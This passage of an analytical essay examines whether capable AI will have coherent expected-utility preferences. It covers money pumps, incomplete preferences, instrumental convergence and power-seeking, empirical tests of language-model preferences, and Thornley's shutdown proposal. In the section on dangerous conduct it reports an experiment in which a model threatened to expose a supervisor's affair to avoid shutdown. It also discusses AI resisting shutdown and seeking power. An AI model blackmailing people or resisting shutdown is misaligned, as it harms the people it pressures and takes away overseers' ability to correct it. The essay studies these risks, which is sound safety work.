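The added term is slightly positive when the agent chose the luckier option and steeply negative when it did not. With λ = 0.003, missing an extra $1,000 feels like losing about $19. Getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 feels like losing about $8,100, and missing $4,000 in this way feels like losing about $163,000. If the two options pay out independently, they score as follows:

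| Option | Average money | Average regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | −15 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | −1,620 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −24,414 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −1,620 | −820 |

In the first choice, the agent avoids the risk of ending up with nothing when it could have had $3,000. In the second, it mostly wants to avoid missing the $4,000. It therefore gives both popular answers, yet it satisfies all four axioms if each outcome in its lotteries includes both what it gets and what it would have got. Koch and colleagues prove this for every utility function of this kind. They also show that the same preferences can violate the axioms, including transitivity, if outcomes include only what the agent receives.

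Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object that this freedom permits absurd choices. In their example, a Russian roulette player must choose between a gun with a 1/6 chance of firing and one with a 1/7 chance. The player's utility function gives a point for surviving with the first gun when the second would have been fatal, but only half a point for the reverse. The first gun's expected score is 5/6 · 1/7 = 5/42 and the second's is ½ · 1/6 · 6/7 = 3/42, so the player picks the deadlier gun.

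Koch and colleagues answer that the same function could suit a judge. Suppose 1/6 of defendants would be rearrested after release and 1/7 after the judge imposes cash bail. A judge might still prefer release, because causing a rearrest through needless bail seems worse than failing to prevent one. The axioms permit both the judge's choice and the player's, so to reject only the player's, we need a view about what it makes sense to care about in each case.

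### Which outcomes may count

The forecast that capable AI will maximize expected utility rules out no behaviour until someone says what counts as an outcome. Gustafsson's rule, which treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, solves this problem for an argument about rationality. But a machine may have preferences that rationality forbids, so the forecast instead needs a claim about what capable machines will actually care about.

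The usual restriction is that the utility function covers only future states of the world, regardless of how the machine brings them about. Under that restriction, an agent that pays three pennies to get back the apple it started with has wasted its money. But the restriction also excludes an agent that cares about keeping its promises. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function will be restricted in this way.

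Yudkowsky thinks this misses the original argument. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding some results more than others, penalizes strategies that end up back where they started, so it would remove any preference for circular trades along with other kinds of waste. A reader replied that this is a good argument for an extra premise that Yudkowsky had previously left unstated, namely that outcomes are what the AI cares about. The premise is a prediction about how developers will train AI, and it could be true of some systems and false of others.

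The same reader imagined a pretend stock market for a class of teenagers who don't care about the fake money and only want prices to show funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another reader answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded coherently. This is true if someone in the market wants the money, but that is again an assumption about goals.

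Developers can also train an AI to have preferences about its own actions. Suppose one trading program maximizes only profit. When that program would make a legal trade, a second program assigns utility 1 to making the same trade. Otherwise, it assigns utility 1 to making no trade. It assigns utility 0 to every other action. The second program maximizes expected utility and performs as well as the first on legal trades.

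Such programs are harder to train, because profits arrive daily while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training a law-abiding imitator of the profit-seeker would take a second training run, and the developer would have to build the profit-seeker first. An existing method, MONA, instead rewards an agent for immediate results plus an overseer's approval of its actions. If we restrict outcomes to states of the world, the forecast that capable AI will maximize expected utility is no longer trivial, but it may be false of systems trained in these ways.

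### Bales's three premises

Bales identifies three premises behind the forecast and rejects them all: that an argument from exploitation supports each axiom, that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across cognitive tasks) will not be exploitable, and that knowing it maximizes expected utility would help us predict its behaviour. Shah's recipe refutes the third premise.

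The premise about the axioms fails because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. If the agent still prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to avoid a chance of C, whether that chance is one in ten or one in a million. The agent gets something for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though the payment may seem excessive.

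An AI might violate continuity if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would not necessarily be easy to exploit by promising it infinite value in return for £100, since it would consider whether the person was lying and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere. Bales suggests we could use models without continuity, or keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption.

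He suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour, and he treats preferences as dispositions to choose. But under Petersen's rule, an agent's choice between B and A− depends on whether it has given up A, so a model of its behaviour has to include its past choices as well as its preference ranking.

Most of the dispute concerns whether AI will avoid exploitation. Bales doubts that AI will lose all its exploitable preferences, even though developers will work hard to make it competent, the market will discard weaker systems, and AI will help to improve AI. Company boards face fierce competition too, yet many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales adds that many animals come closer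 to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because an intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, which give its preferences more ways to conflict.

He mainly argues that full immunity to money pumps is not worth the effort. A money pump can harm an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Anyone in that position could use threats, lies or better information instead, and these also work on expected utility maximizers. Developers might do better to teach the AI about finance than to make it fully immune. Exact expected utility maximization is also computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough possible states of the world.

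An AI with cyclic preferences may not prefer a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a successor that preferred A to C would choose A over C when the original AI would choose C.

This argument is weaker when an agent can waste resources without anyone exploiting it. The traveller who circles between three cities by taxi loses time and money this way, and the loss would show up in a training process that measures results. The argument is stronger for preferential gaps, because an agent loses through a gap only if it meets particular offers in a particular order.

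Bales concludes that optimization will probably push AI towards approximating an expected utility maximizer, mainly in situations it often encounters or where people might exploit it. To predict its behaviour, we would also need to know what its utility function is like, which we might learn by studying current training methods. Once we know that much about an AI's goals, the expected utility formalism may add little, so he recommends using it alongside game theory and less formal accounts of goal-directed behaviour.

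### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts Shah's recipe but denies that it makes coherence irrelevant. The recipe shows only that an expected utility maximizer could behave in any way, and some behaviour may still be much more likely than the rest. An agent also doesn't become coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it, since coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce the behaviour.

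She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

Grace's example of a machine is an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a dollar off for evening-only access. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and gym access but weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change, and its developer and user have a reason to change it. The pressure to become coherent can therefore come from the agent or from whoever builds and selects it. Grace adds that coherent competitors may also have an advantage.

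She expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is less likely to acquire an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. Since the reformed agent wastes less, she expects it to pursue its goals more forcefully.

In this example, she describes a preferential gap. The agent has no preference between a red ball and either ten or fifteen blue ones, though it presumably prefers fifteen blue balls to ten. It can lose five blue balls by trading fifteen for the red ball and then trading the red ball for ten. The agent could prevent this by fixing the exchange rate at twelve, but also by remembering that it gave up fifteen and refusing to accept fewer, as Thornley's policy requires. The agent is therefore under pressure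 to stop wasting blue balls, but it can do so without completing its preferences.

Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still give inconsistent answers to Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee of it.

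Some readers of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) thought he underestimated the pressure on agents to maximize expected utility. One objected that real agents don't know which trades are coming, and compared Thornley's assumption that they do to saying you could always win at chess if you knew your opponent's moves. Another thought agents would look more like expected utility maximizers once the model included time and trades across time. Uncertainty about later offers does make some preferential gaps more harmful, as in the single-sweetening pump. In the single-souring pump, however, an agent needs only memory to avoid the loss.

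Training can close gaps in an agent's preferences more directly than exploitation can. Reinforcement learning usually scores each attempt with a number and strengthens whatever behavior raises the average score. If the score counts the Fabergé egg and the wedding album equally and adds something for a dollar, an agent that sometimes takes the album over the egg plus a dollar loses reward, and further training will tend to correct it. The agent loses this reward in a single choice, so it can't avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down. Ranking gambles by their average score also satisfies independence, so this kind of training rewards choosing by expected score.

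This seems a better reason for the forecast than any money pump argument, but it applies only to outcomes that training compares on one scale. A developer who wants the agent to have a preferential gap between two options can use a reward that doesn't compare them.

### Is there a simpler agent with complete preferences?

One critic of incomplete preferences argues, without appealing to losses, that for any interesting and capable agent with incomplete preferences, we can construct a similarly powerful agent with complete ones, which will often be simpler and more natural. On this view, anyone who can build an agent that follows Petersen's rule can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which doesn't need it.

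The claim about power is largely right. Under the conditions given earlier, an agent with several utility functions follows a plan that maximizes some weighted average of them. An agent with that average as its only utility function could follow the same plan.

The claim about simplicity also has some merit. Shah wasn't defending it, but he observes that a utility function is a compact way to describe choices. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, but a utility function needs only a hundred numbers to cover every pair and every lottery over those outcomes. An agent with two utility functions needs two hundred numbers and a record of what it has turned down.

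It is unclear how likely such an agent is. Its simplicity makes it more likely only if training selects for simplicity, and preferences that are short to write down may still be hard for training to reach. Something also has to determine the album's dollar value relative to the egg's. If the developer doesn't compare them and the training data contains no comparison, the more natural result may be an agent with no preference between them.

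As Thornley told Wentworth, an agent's incomplete preferences give it no reason to fill the gaps in them, even if it can, though it may not object to doing so. An agent with a complete ranking has a reason to resist acquiring gaps, because its later self might then choose something it now considers worse. But an agent with gaps has no such reason to resist a complete ranking that respects its existing preferences. If AI systems repeatedly modify themselves or train successors for other purposes, gaps may therefore disappear by accident more often than they appear. How much this matters depends on how often such changes affect preferences.

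### From expected utility to dangerous conduct

An AI could satisfy every axiom and still be harmless. Shah asks us to imagine a universe in which an AI can predict everything with certainty. The axioms about lotteries would barely apply there, leaving little except transitivity, which requires an AI that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Nobody could infer from this alone that the AI threatens humanity. Yet if a dangerous AI is possible in our universe, it should be possible in that one too.

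The usual link between capable agents and danger is instrumental convergence, the idea that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that authors often run together:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

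The fact that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. We also need a premise about everything the agent wants and how much weight it gives to each goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same point about survival. Staying switched on may serve one of an AI's goals while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. Similarly, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked.

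The claim about disempowerment needs an even stronger premise. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to take over the world. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that the amount of it the AI could achieve would outweigh the harm.

Some researchers have tried to support such claims by counting possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) considered shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could reach. They showed that, under certain symmetry conditions, at least as many shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. Since shutdown leaves an agent with no options, agents with shuffled rewards will tend to avoid it.

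Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the AI only counts sheep and can never leave. With enough of these states, the theorem favours entering Dreamland. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible AI would instead treat Dreamland much like shutdown, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

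Shuffling is also a poor model of how agents get their goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was never close to having the opposite preference. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) add training to the model, but they assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Thorstad objects that, on that assumption, an AI trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone, but current models generalize better than that.

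The best reply to Thorstad considers a single goal instead of counting goals. Suppose an AI cares only about keeping one particular house safe. A little more power always makes the house a little safer, so the AI will take the power unless something else it values outweighs the gain. People who decline to rob banks have such values. An AI will have them only if training instils them, and they must be strong enough to outweigh every gain it could make, including gains that never came up in training. Chess programs plan superbly without seeking power because they consider only legal moves. A general agent that understands the world will recognize that power could help it achieve its goals, and developers increasingly reward such agents for their results on long tasks.

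Thorstad answers that language models already understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act when pursuing a goal. Thorstad's paper on shutdown discusses an experiment in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to switch it off and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad considers such experiments too limited to show that future AI would resist being shut down when it was about to cause a catastrophe, but they do test how a model acts as well as how it answers questions.

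Incomplete preferences offer no general protection against power-seeking. If every utility function in the set representing an agent's preferences ranks having more resources above having fewer, the agent prefers more resources, even if its preferences are incomplete elsewhere. Incompleteness can make an agent safer only if the agent lacks a preference between the right outcomes, such as being shut down and continuing to run.

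## Do current language models have complete and consistent preferences?

We can test whether an AI lacks a preference between two outcomes by offering it the choice and observing what it does. This is easy with language models because a researcher can give them thousands of choices. But most studies require the model to answer "A" or "B", which makes a preferential gap look the same as a tie.

### What a test would have to show

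Suppose a model choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album picks each half the time. It may be indifferent, it may have a gap in its preferences, or its judgments may be noisy. Sweetening an item, here by adding a dollar, helps to tell these apart. In the table, egg+ and album+ are the sweetened items, and the figures show how often the agent picks the first item in each pair.

| Agent | Egg or album | Egg+ or egg | Album+ or album | Egg+ or album |
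|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap, settled by a coin toss | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tie, with the same noise on every item | 50% | 60%, say | 60% | 60% |
| Tie, with far more noise on the album | 50% | about 100% | about 50% | about 50% |

Even the pattern that suggests a gap in preferences isn't conclusive, because a model without a gap would also produce it if its error in judging the egg varied from trial to trial but was the same for the egg and egg+ within each trial. And an agent that settles its gaps by habit, always taking the egg, makes the same choices as an agent that prefers the egg.

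Such habits are common. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios, labelled A and B. They scored each model from 0, if it put all its probability on one label, to 1, if it split the probability evenly. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, so a decisive answer doesn't prove that a model has a preference. Researchers usually present each pair in both orders and average the results, but averaging turns the habit into a 50% share for each option, which again could mean a tie, a gap or noise.

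*Incoherent Values?* (2026) seems to come closest to a sweetening test, because it compares graded versions of one option with a fixed alternative. Its slides give A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+ as an example of incoherence and conclude that language models have some way to go before they are fully coherent. But the models again had to answer "A" or "B". An agent with a preferential gap between B and both versions of A would produce the same cycle if it happened to choose A over B in one question and B over A+ in another, so some of these apparent cycles may reflect gaps.

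Other researchers have let models decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When stating their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B (2025) mostly answered "Depends", which is closer to a gap in preferences than "Equal Preference" is, though it may only mean that the question left out something relevant. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' preferences among countries differed greatly depending on whether the answer scale had a neutral point.

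Models may also be poor at recognizing gaps in preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models written lists of preferences and asked which of two bundles ranked higher according to the lists. In one experiment, the two models tested almost never said so when the lists didn't determine an answer, although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. The preferences weren't the models' own, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's report that its own preferences have no gaps.

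### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented influential evidence that language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. All the models, including GPT-4o (2024), date from before February 2025. The researchers put the questions to each model repeatedly, in both orders, and fitted a noisy utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

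P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better, using scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as their measure of scale. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of randomly chosen triads in the largest models. The researchers then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. This held even for lotteries without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average over the possible candidates.

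Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, measuring how confidently a model chose and how consistently it did so when the wording changed. Larger models were more decisive. But an agent that is indifferent between many outcomes would score badly even though its preferences are complete. Incomplete preferences would also go undetected in an agent that fills the gaps by habit, because it would score well. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive answers could still be randomly arranged, so they also looked at cycles.

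The low rate of cycles does put some limit on gaps. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap will choose in a circle a quarter of the time among the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album, or among any three options that it can't compare with one another. If cycles make up less than 1% of triads, fewer than one triad in 25 can be of either kind. However, a random triad seldom contains two versions of the same thing, and a gap between two options causes no cycle if the third is clearly better or worse than both.

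The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted variances can account for some gaps. If the album has a very large variance, the formula gives the last row of the table, where a dollar decides the choice between two eggs but hardly affects the choice between egg+ and the album. To detect the gap, researchers would also have to offer a choice between album+ and the album.

The lottery results are some evidence that larger models satisfy independence, since the axiom requires the utility of a lottery to be an average of this kind. But Allais's choices depend on a single percentage point of probability, and a model could easily violate independence on that scale and still have a small average error.

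### One noisy ordering or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one ordering plus random error could explain a model's choices. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen 2.5 14B (2024), DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B (all 2025), and Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B (both 2026). Each model had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders.

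The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. If the rates are 80% and 70%, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B violated this principle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

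Chawla and colleagues measured how far models fell short of this principle on average and compared that with the shortfall a single noisy preference ordering would produce. They could reject a single ordering for nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when they looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time, so prompt effects can't account for them.

An agent that settles a preferential gap by coin toss would also fail this test. It always picks egg+ over the egg and picks the egg over the album half the time, so it should always pick egg+ over the album, but it does so only half the time. A sweetening test is therefore a special case of the test that these models failed. Failing it doesn't establish a gap, though, because the agent with a very noisy view of the album fails in the same way. The principle holds only if the noise has the same distribution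 for every item, so the result doesn't rule out every single utility function with noise, although Chawla and colleagues describe it as doing so. The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise differ between outcomes.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings and follows one, drawn at random, each time it answers, apart from some errors and some purely random picks. They summarize the fitted mixture by an effective number of orderings, which depends on how often the model uses each one. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4.

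| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Isotopes | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. The highest numbers may also be less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

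Two results in the table count against interpreting it as evidence of conflicting values. OLMo 3 has almost five orderings for city populations, where there is a right answer, so a small model may just have several inconsistent ways of guessing. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit found only one ordering, so the mixture can't explain the violations there. Chawla and colleagues mention that intransitive choices could also come from comparisons along several dimensions or from errors that are correlated between items.

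A mixture of orderings resembles the sets of utility functions that represent incomplete preferences. If all the orderings agree on a pair, the model reliably picks the option they rank higher, and if they disagree, its choice varies. But a model that draws an ordering and follows it has a complete ranking every time it chooses. Unlike incomplete preferences, the mixture also determines how often the model chooses each option.

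The difference would show in a sequence of offers. Suppose a model starts with the egg and a dollar, and is equally likely to draw a ranking with the album at the top or at the bottom. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, then a quarter of the time it will swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. An agent that has a gap in its preferences and follows Petersen's rule would never do this. If the model instead keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation, it will behave like an agent with complete preferences within each conversation, but its choices will vary between conversations. Chawla and colleagues used separate comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens.

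### Direct tests of the axioms

Buchanan and Foster report near-perfect completeness for most of their twelve models, which range from Gemma 2 and GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 (2026). However, their measure of completeness is whether the model's one-word answer is one of the labels offered. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) had the lowest score, 0.758, because it put about a quarter of its probability on other words. A model whose preferences were incomplete for every pair of options could still score 1 by always answering "A".

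The transitivity results are more informative. The models chose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and their choices were transitive in 95.7% to 100% of the relevant triads, except for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), for which the figure was 85.7%. Each portfolio has only two numerical features, so a simple formula is enough to rank them all consistently.

The models scored lower on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with scores ranging from 0.122 to 0.920. This condition requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when the menu also includes a third option worse than both. A score of 0.5 for one comparison means that the third option changed the odds by a factor of three. Despite the similar name, this condition is not the independence axiom, which Buchanan and Foster did not test. An agent with Allais's preferences could get a perfect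 score on their measure.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) set out to test all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*, using models that included Qwen3 4B and 8B and OLMo 3 7B (all 2025).

| Axiom | What the model had to do | Who could pass while violating the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Give the same answer whichever option came first, without calling the options incomparable | An agent that settles its gaps by habit |
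| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three options, such as lying, telling the truth or staying silent when a life is at stake | An agent with a gap where transitivity requires a preference |
| Continuity | Switch only once between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10 as the chance of $30 rises | An agent that violates continuity only when a life is at stake |
| Independence | Keep the same preference after both options are mixed with a third | An agent with Allais's preferences |

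The last entry applies to the example that Tak and colleagues print. The model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better, so even someone who gives Allais's popular answers would take it. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximize monetary gain, which supplies the preference that the test should measure.

Models that reasoned step by step before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports widespread violations that become much less common with more reasoning. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without step-by-step reasoning often fail even the basic requirements. Given how their study scored completeness, some of those failures may reflect a tendency to pick the first option.

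In another experiment, more relevant to independence, they estimated how Qwen3 weighs probabilities when it reasons and found that the weights were close to the actual probabilities. In rank-dependent theory, which explains Allais's choices by distorted weights, an agent with undistorted weights maximizes expected utility.

The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance with the same expected value. This resembles the usual reaction to Ellsberg's urn, but it doesn't by itself violate expected utility theory. The model may have been pessimistic about the unknown chance, or may have used the known odds to break an exact tie. Adding a dollar to the unknown bet would rule out a tie.

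Direct tests of Allais's choices on models from 2025 or 2026 seem rare. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave the problem to text-davinci-003 (2022), which violated independence in the opposite direction from most people. A model that maximized expected money would satisfy independence, choosing L₂, with an expected value of $1.39 million, over the certain million, and L₄, with an expected value of $500,000, over L₃, with $110,000. A test of current models would need new numbers, because they were probably trained on many discussions of the original problem.

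### Gambles and newer models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) therefore used new gambles similar to the classic ones. It compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 people and of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025), matched this agent closely, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 (2025) had correlations below 0.5, and their choices depended much more on the order of the options and on whether results were described as gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

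*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found a similar divide between models. GPT-5.2 (2025), Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 (both 2026) and two other models took a gamble in at least 94.3% of trials when its expected value was higher than the alternative's, and in at most 10% when its expected value was lower. GPT-4o mini (2024) took the gamble in more than half of the trials where it had the lower expected value.

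In the most recent results, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The estimated sure amount that a model valued as highly as the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Since the sure amounts were whole numbers, a model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens but prefers 10 tokens to the gamble scores about 9.5, so GPT-5.6 is as close to risk-neutral as the method can show. Rewording the question or reordering the options had almost no effect on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 (all 2026).

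Claude Opus 5 (2026) was an exception. Swapping the positions of the options moved its estimate by almost a token, and showing it all the sure amounts together rather than one at a time made a difference of about 1.5 tokens. It was also more risk-averse and more sensitive to the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't inevitably make models risk-neutral.

These gambles can't reveal a violation of independence. An agent could weigh a probability of one half correctly, distort every other probability, and still look risk-neutral here. Risk aversion doesn't violate independence either, since an expected utility maximizer may value each additional token less than the last.

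Other results complicate the trend. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers on tasks about preferences became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) put risky choices into stories about sport, careers and business mergers, and wording affected o3 (2025), which reasons before it answers, at least as systematically as it affected models that don't. One explanation may be that sums of money prompt models to calculate and stories don't. If so, models match expected value closely in the cases where gaps in their preferences are least likely anyway. A model that maximizes expected money satisfies all four axioms for gambles over money, but we can't infer from this how it would choose between the egg and the album.

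### Do the fitted preferences guide behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to the forced choices of seven models: DeepSeek V3.2 (2025), and GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus (all 2026). The outcomes were either policies or lives saved, with the lives differing by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and an accuracy of at least 0.889 for every combination of model and outcome type. Since a coin toss can't be predicted better than half the time, at most about 11% of the held-out choices can have been coin tosses. This leaves little room for preference gaps that a model settles at random, but it doesn't limit those that a model settles by habit.

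Zhou and Ackerman then checked whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Other language models then judged pairs of results without knowing which outcome had been on offer.

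| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any task. The other rows show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The last row shows that the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund.

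*Do LLMs have desires*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that appeals for effort improved results on writing tasks but made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The researchers chose writing tasks for this reason, which weakens the objection that the models already do their best whatever is at stake. A better objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. But a model that did not believe in the sponsor would have had no obvious reason to do worse work for a harmful cause either, unless it was reacting to the harmful words themselves.

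The result matters for the coherence argument because preferences can lead an agent into dominated plans only if they govern what it does. A utility function that fits a model's answers about hypothetical outcomes may not describe anything the model pursues. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a partial link between preferences and behavior. As Zhou and Ackerman summarize it, models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and their refusals followed the same pattern, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's fitted utilities may therefore better predict what it will recommend than how hard it will work to bring it about.

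## Can an AI be trained to have incomplete preferences?

The gaps and inconsistencies in current models' choices are by-products of training for other purposes. Thornley proposes deliberately giving an AI one very large gap, so that it has no preference about when people shut it down.

Thornley intends this as a backstop. Developers will first try to make an AI want what people want, or at least make it averse to resisting shutdown. But both targets depend on complicated human judgments. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it delays it by manipulating its user, but not if it delays it by doing good work. Training could miss such targets, so Thornley looks for a simpler condition that would stop an AI from resisting shutdown even if it had learned the wrong goals.

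### Why completeness gets in the way

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley considers an agent that makes money for its user. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, from when it starts running until someone shuts it down. To be useful, the agent must prefer a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to an equally long one in which it makes $1.

If an agent has complete preferences and prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to one that earns $1, a short trajectory can tie with at most one of them. If it ties with the $1 trajectory, the agent prefers the $2 trajectory to the short one and has a reason to delay shutdown. If it ties with the $2 trajectory, the agent prefers the short one to the $1 trajectory and has a reason to bring shutdown forward. With a hundred long trajectories that each earn a different amount, the agent has a preference about shutdown in at least 99 of the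 comparisons.

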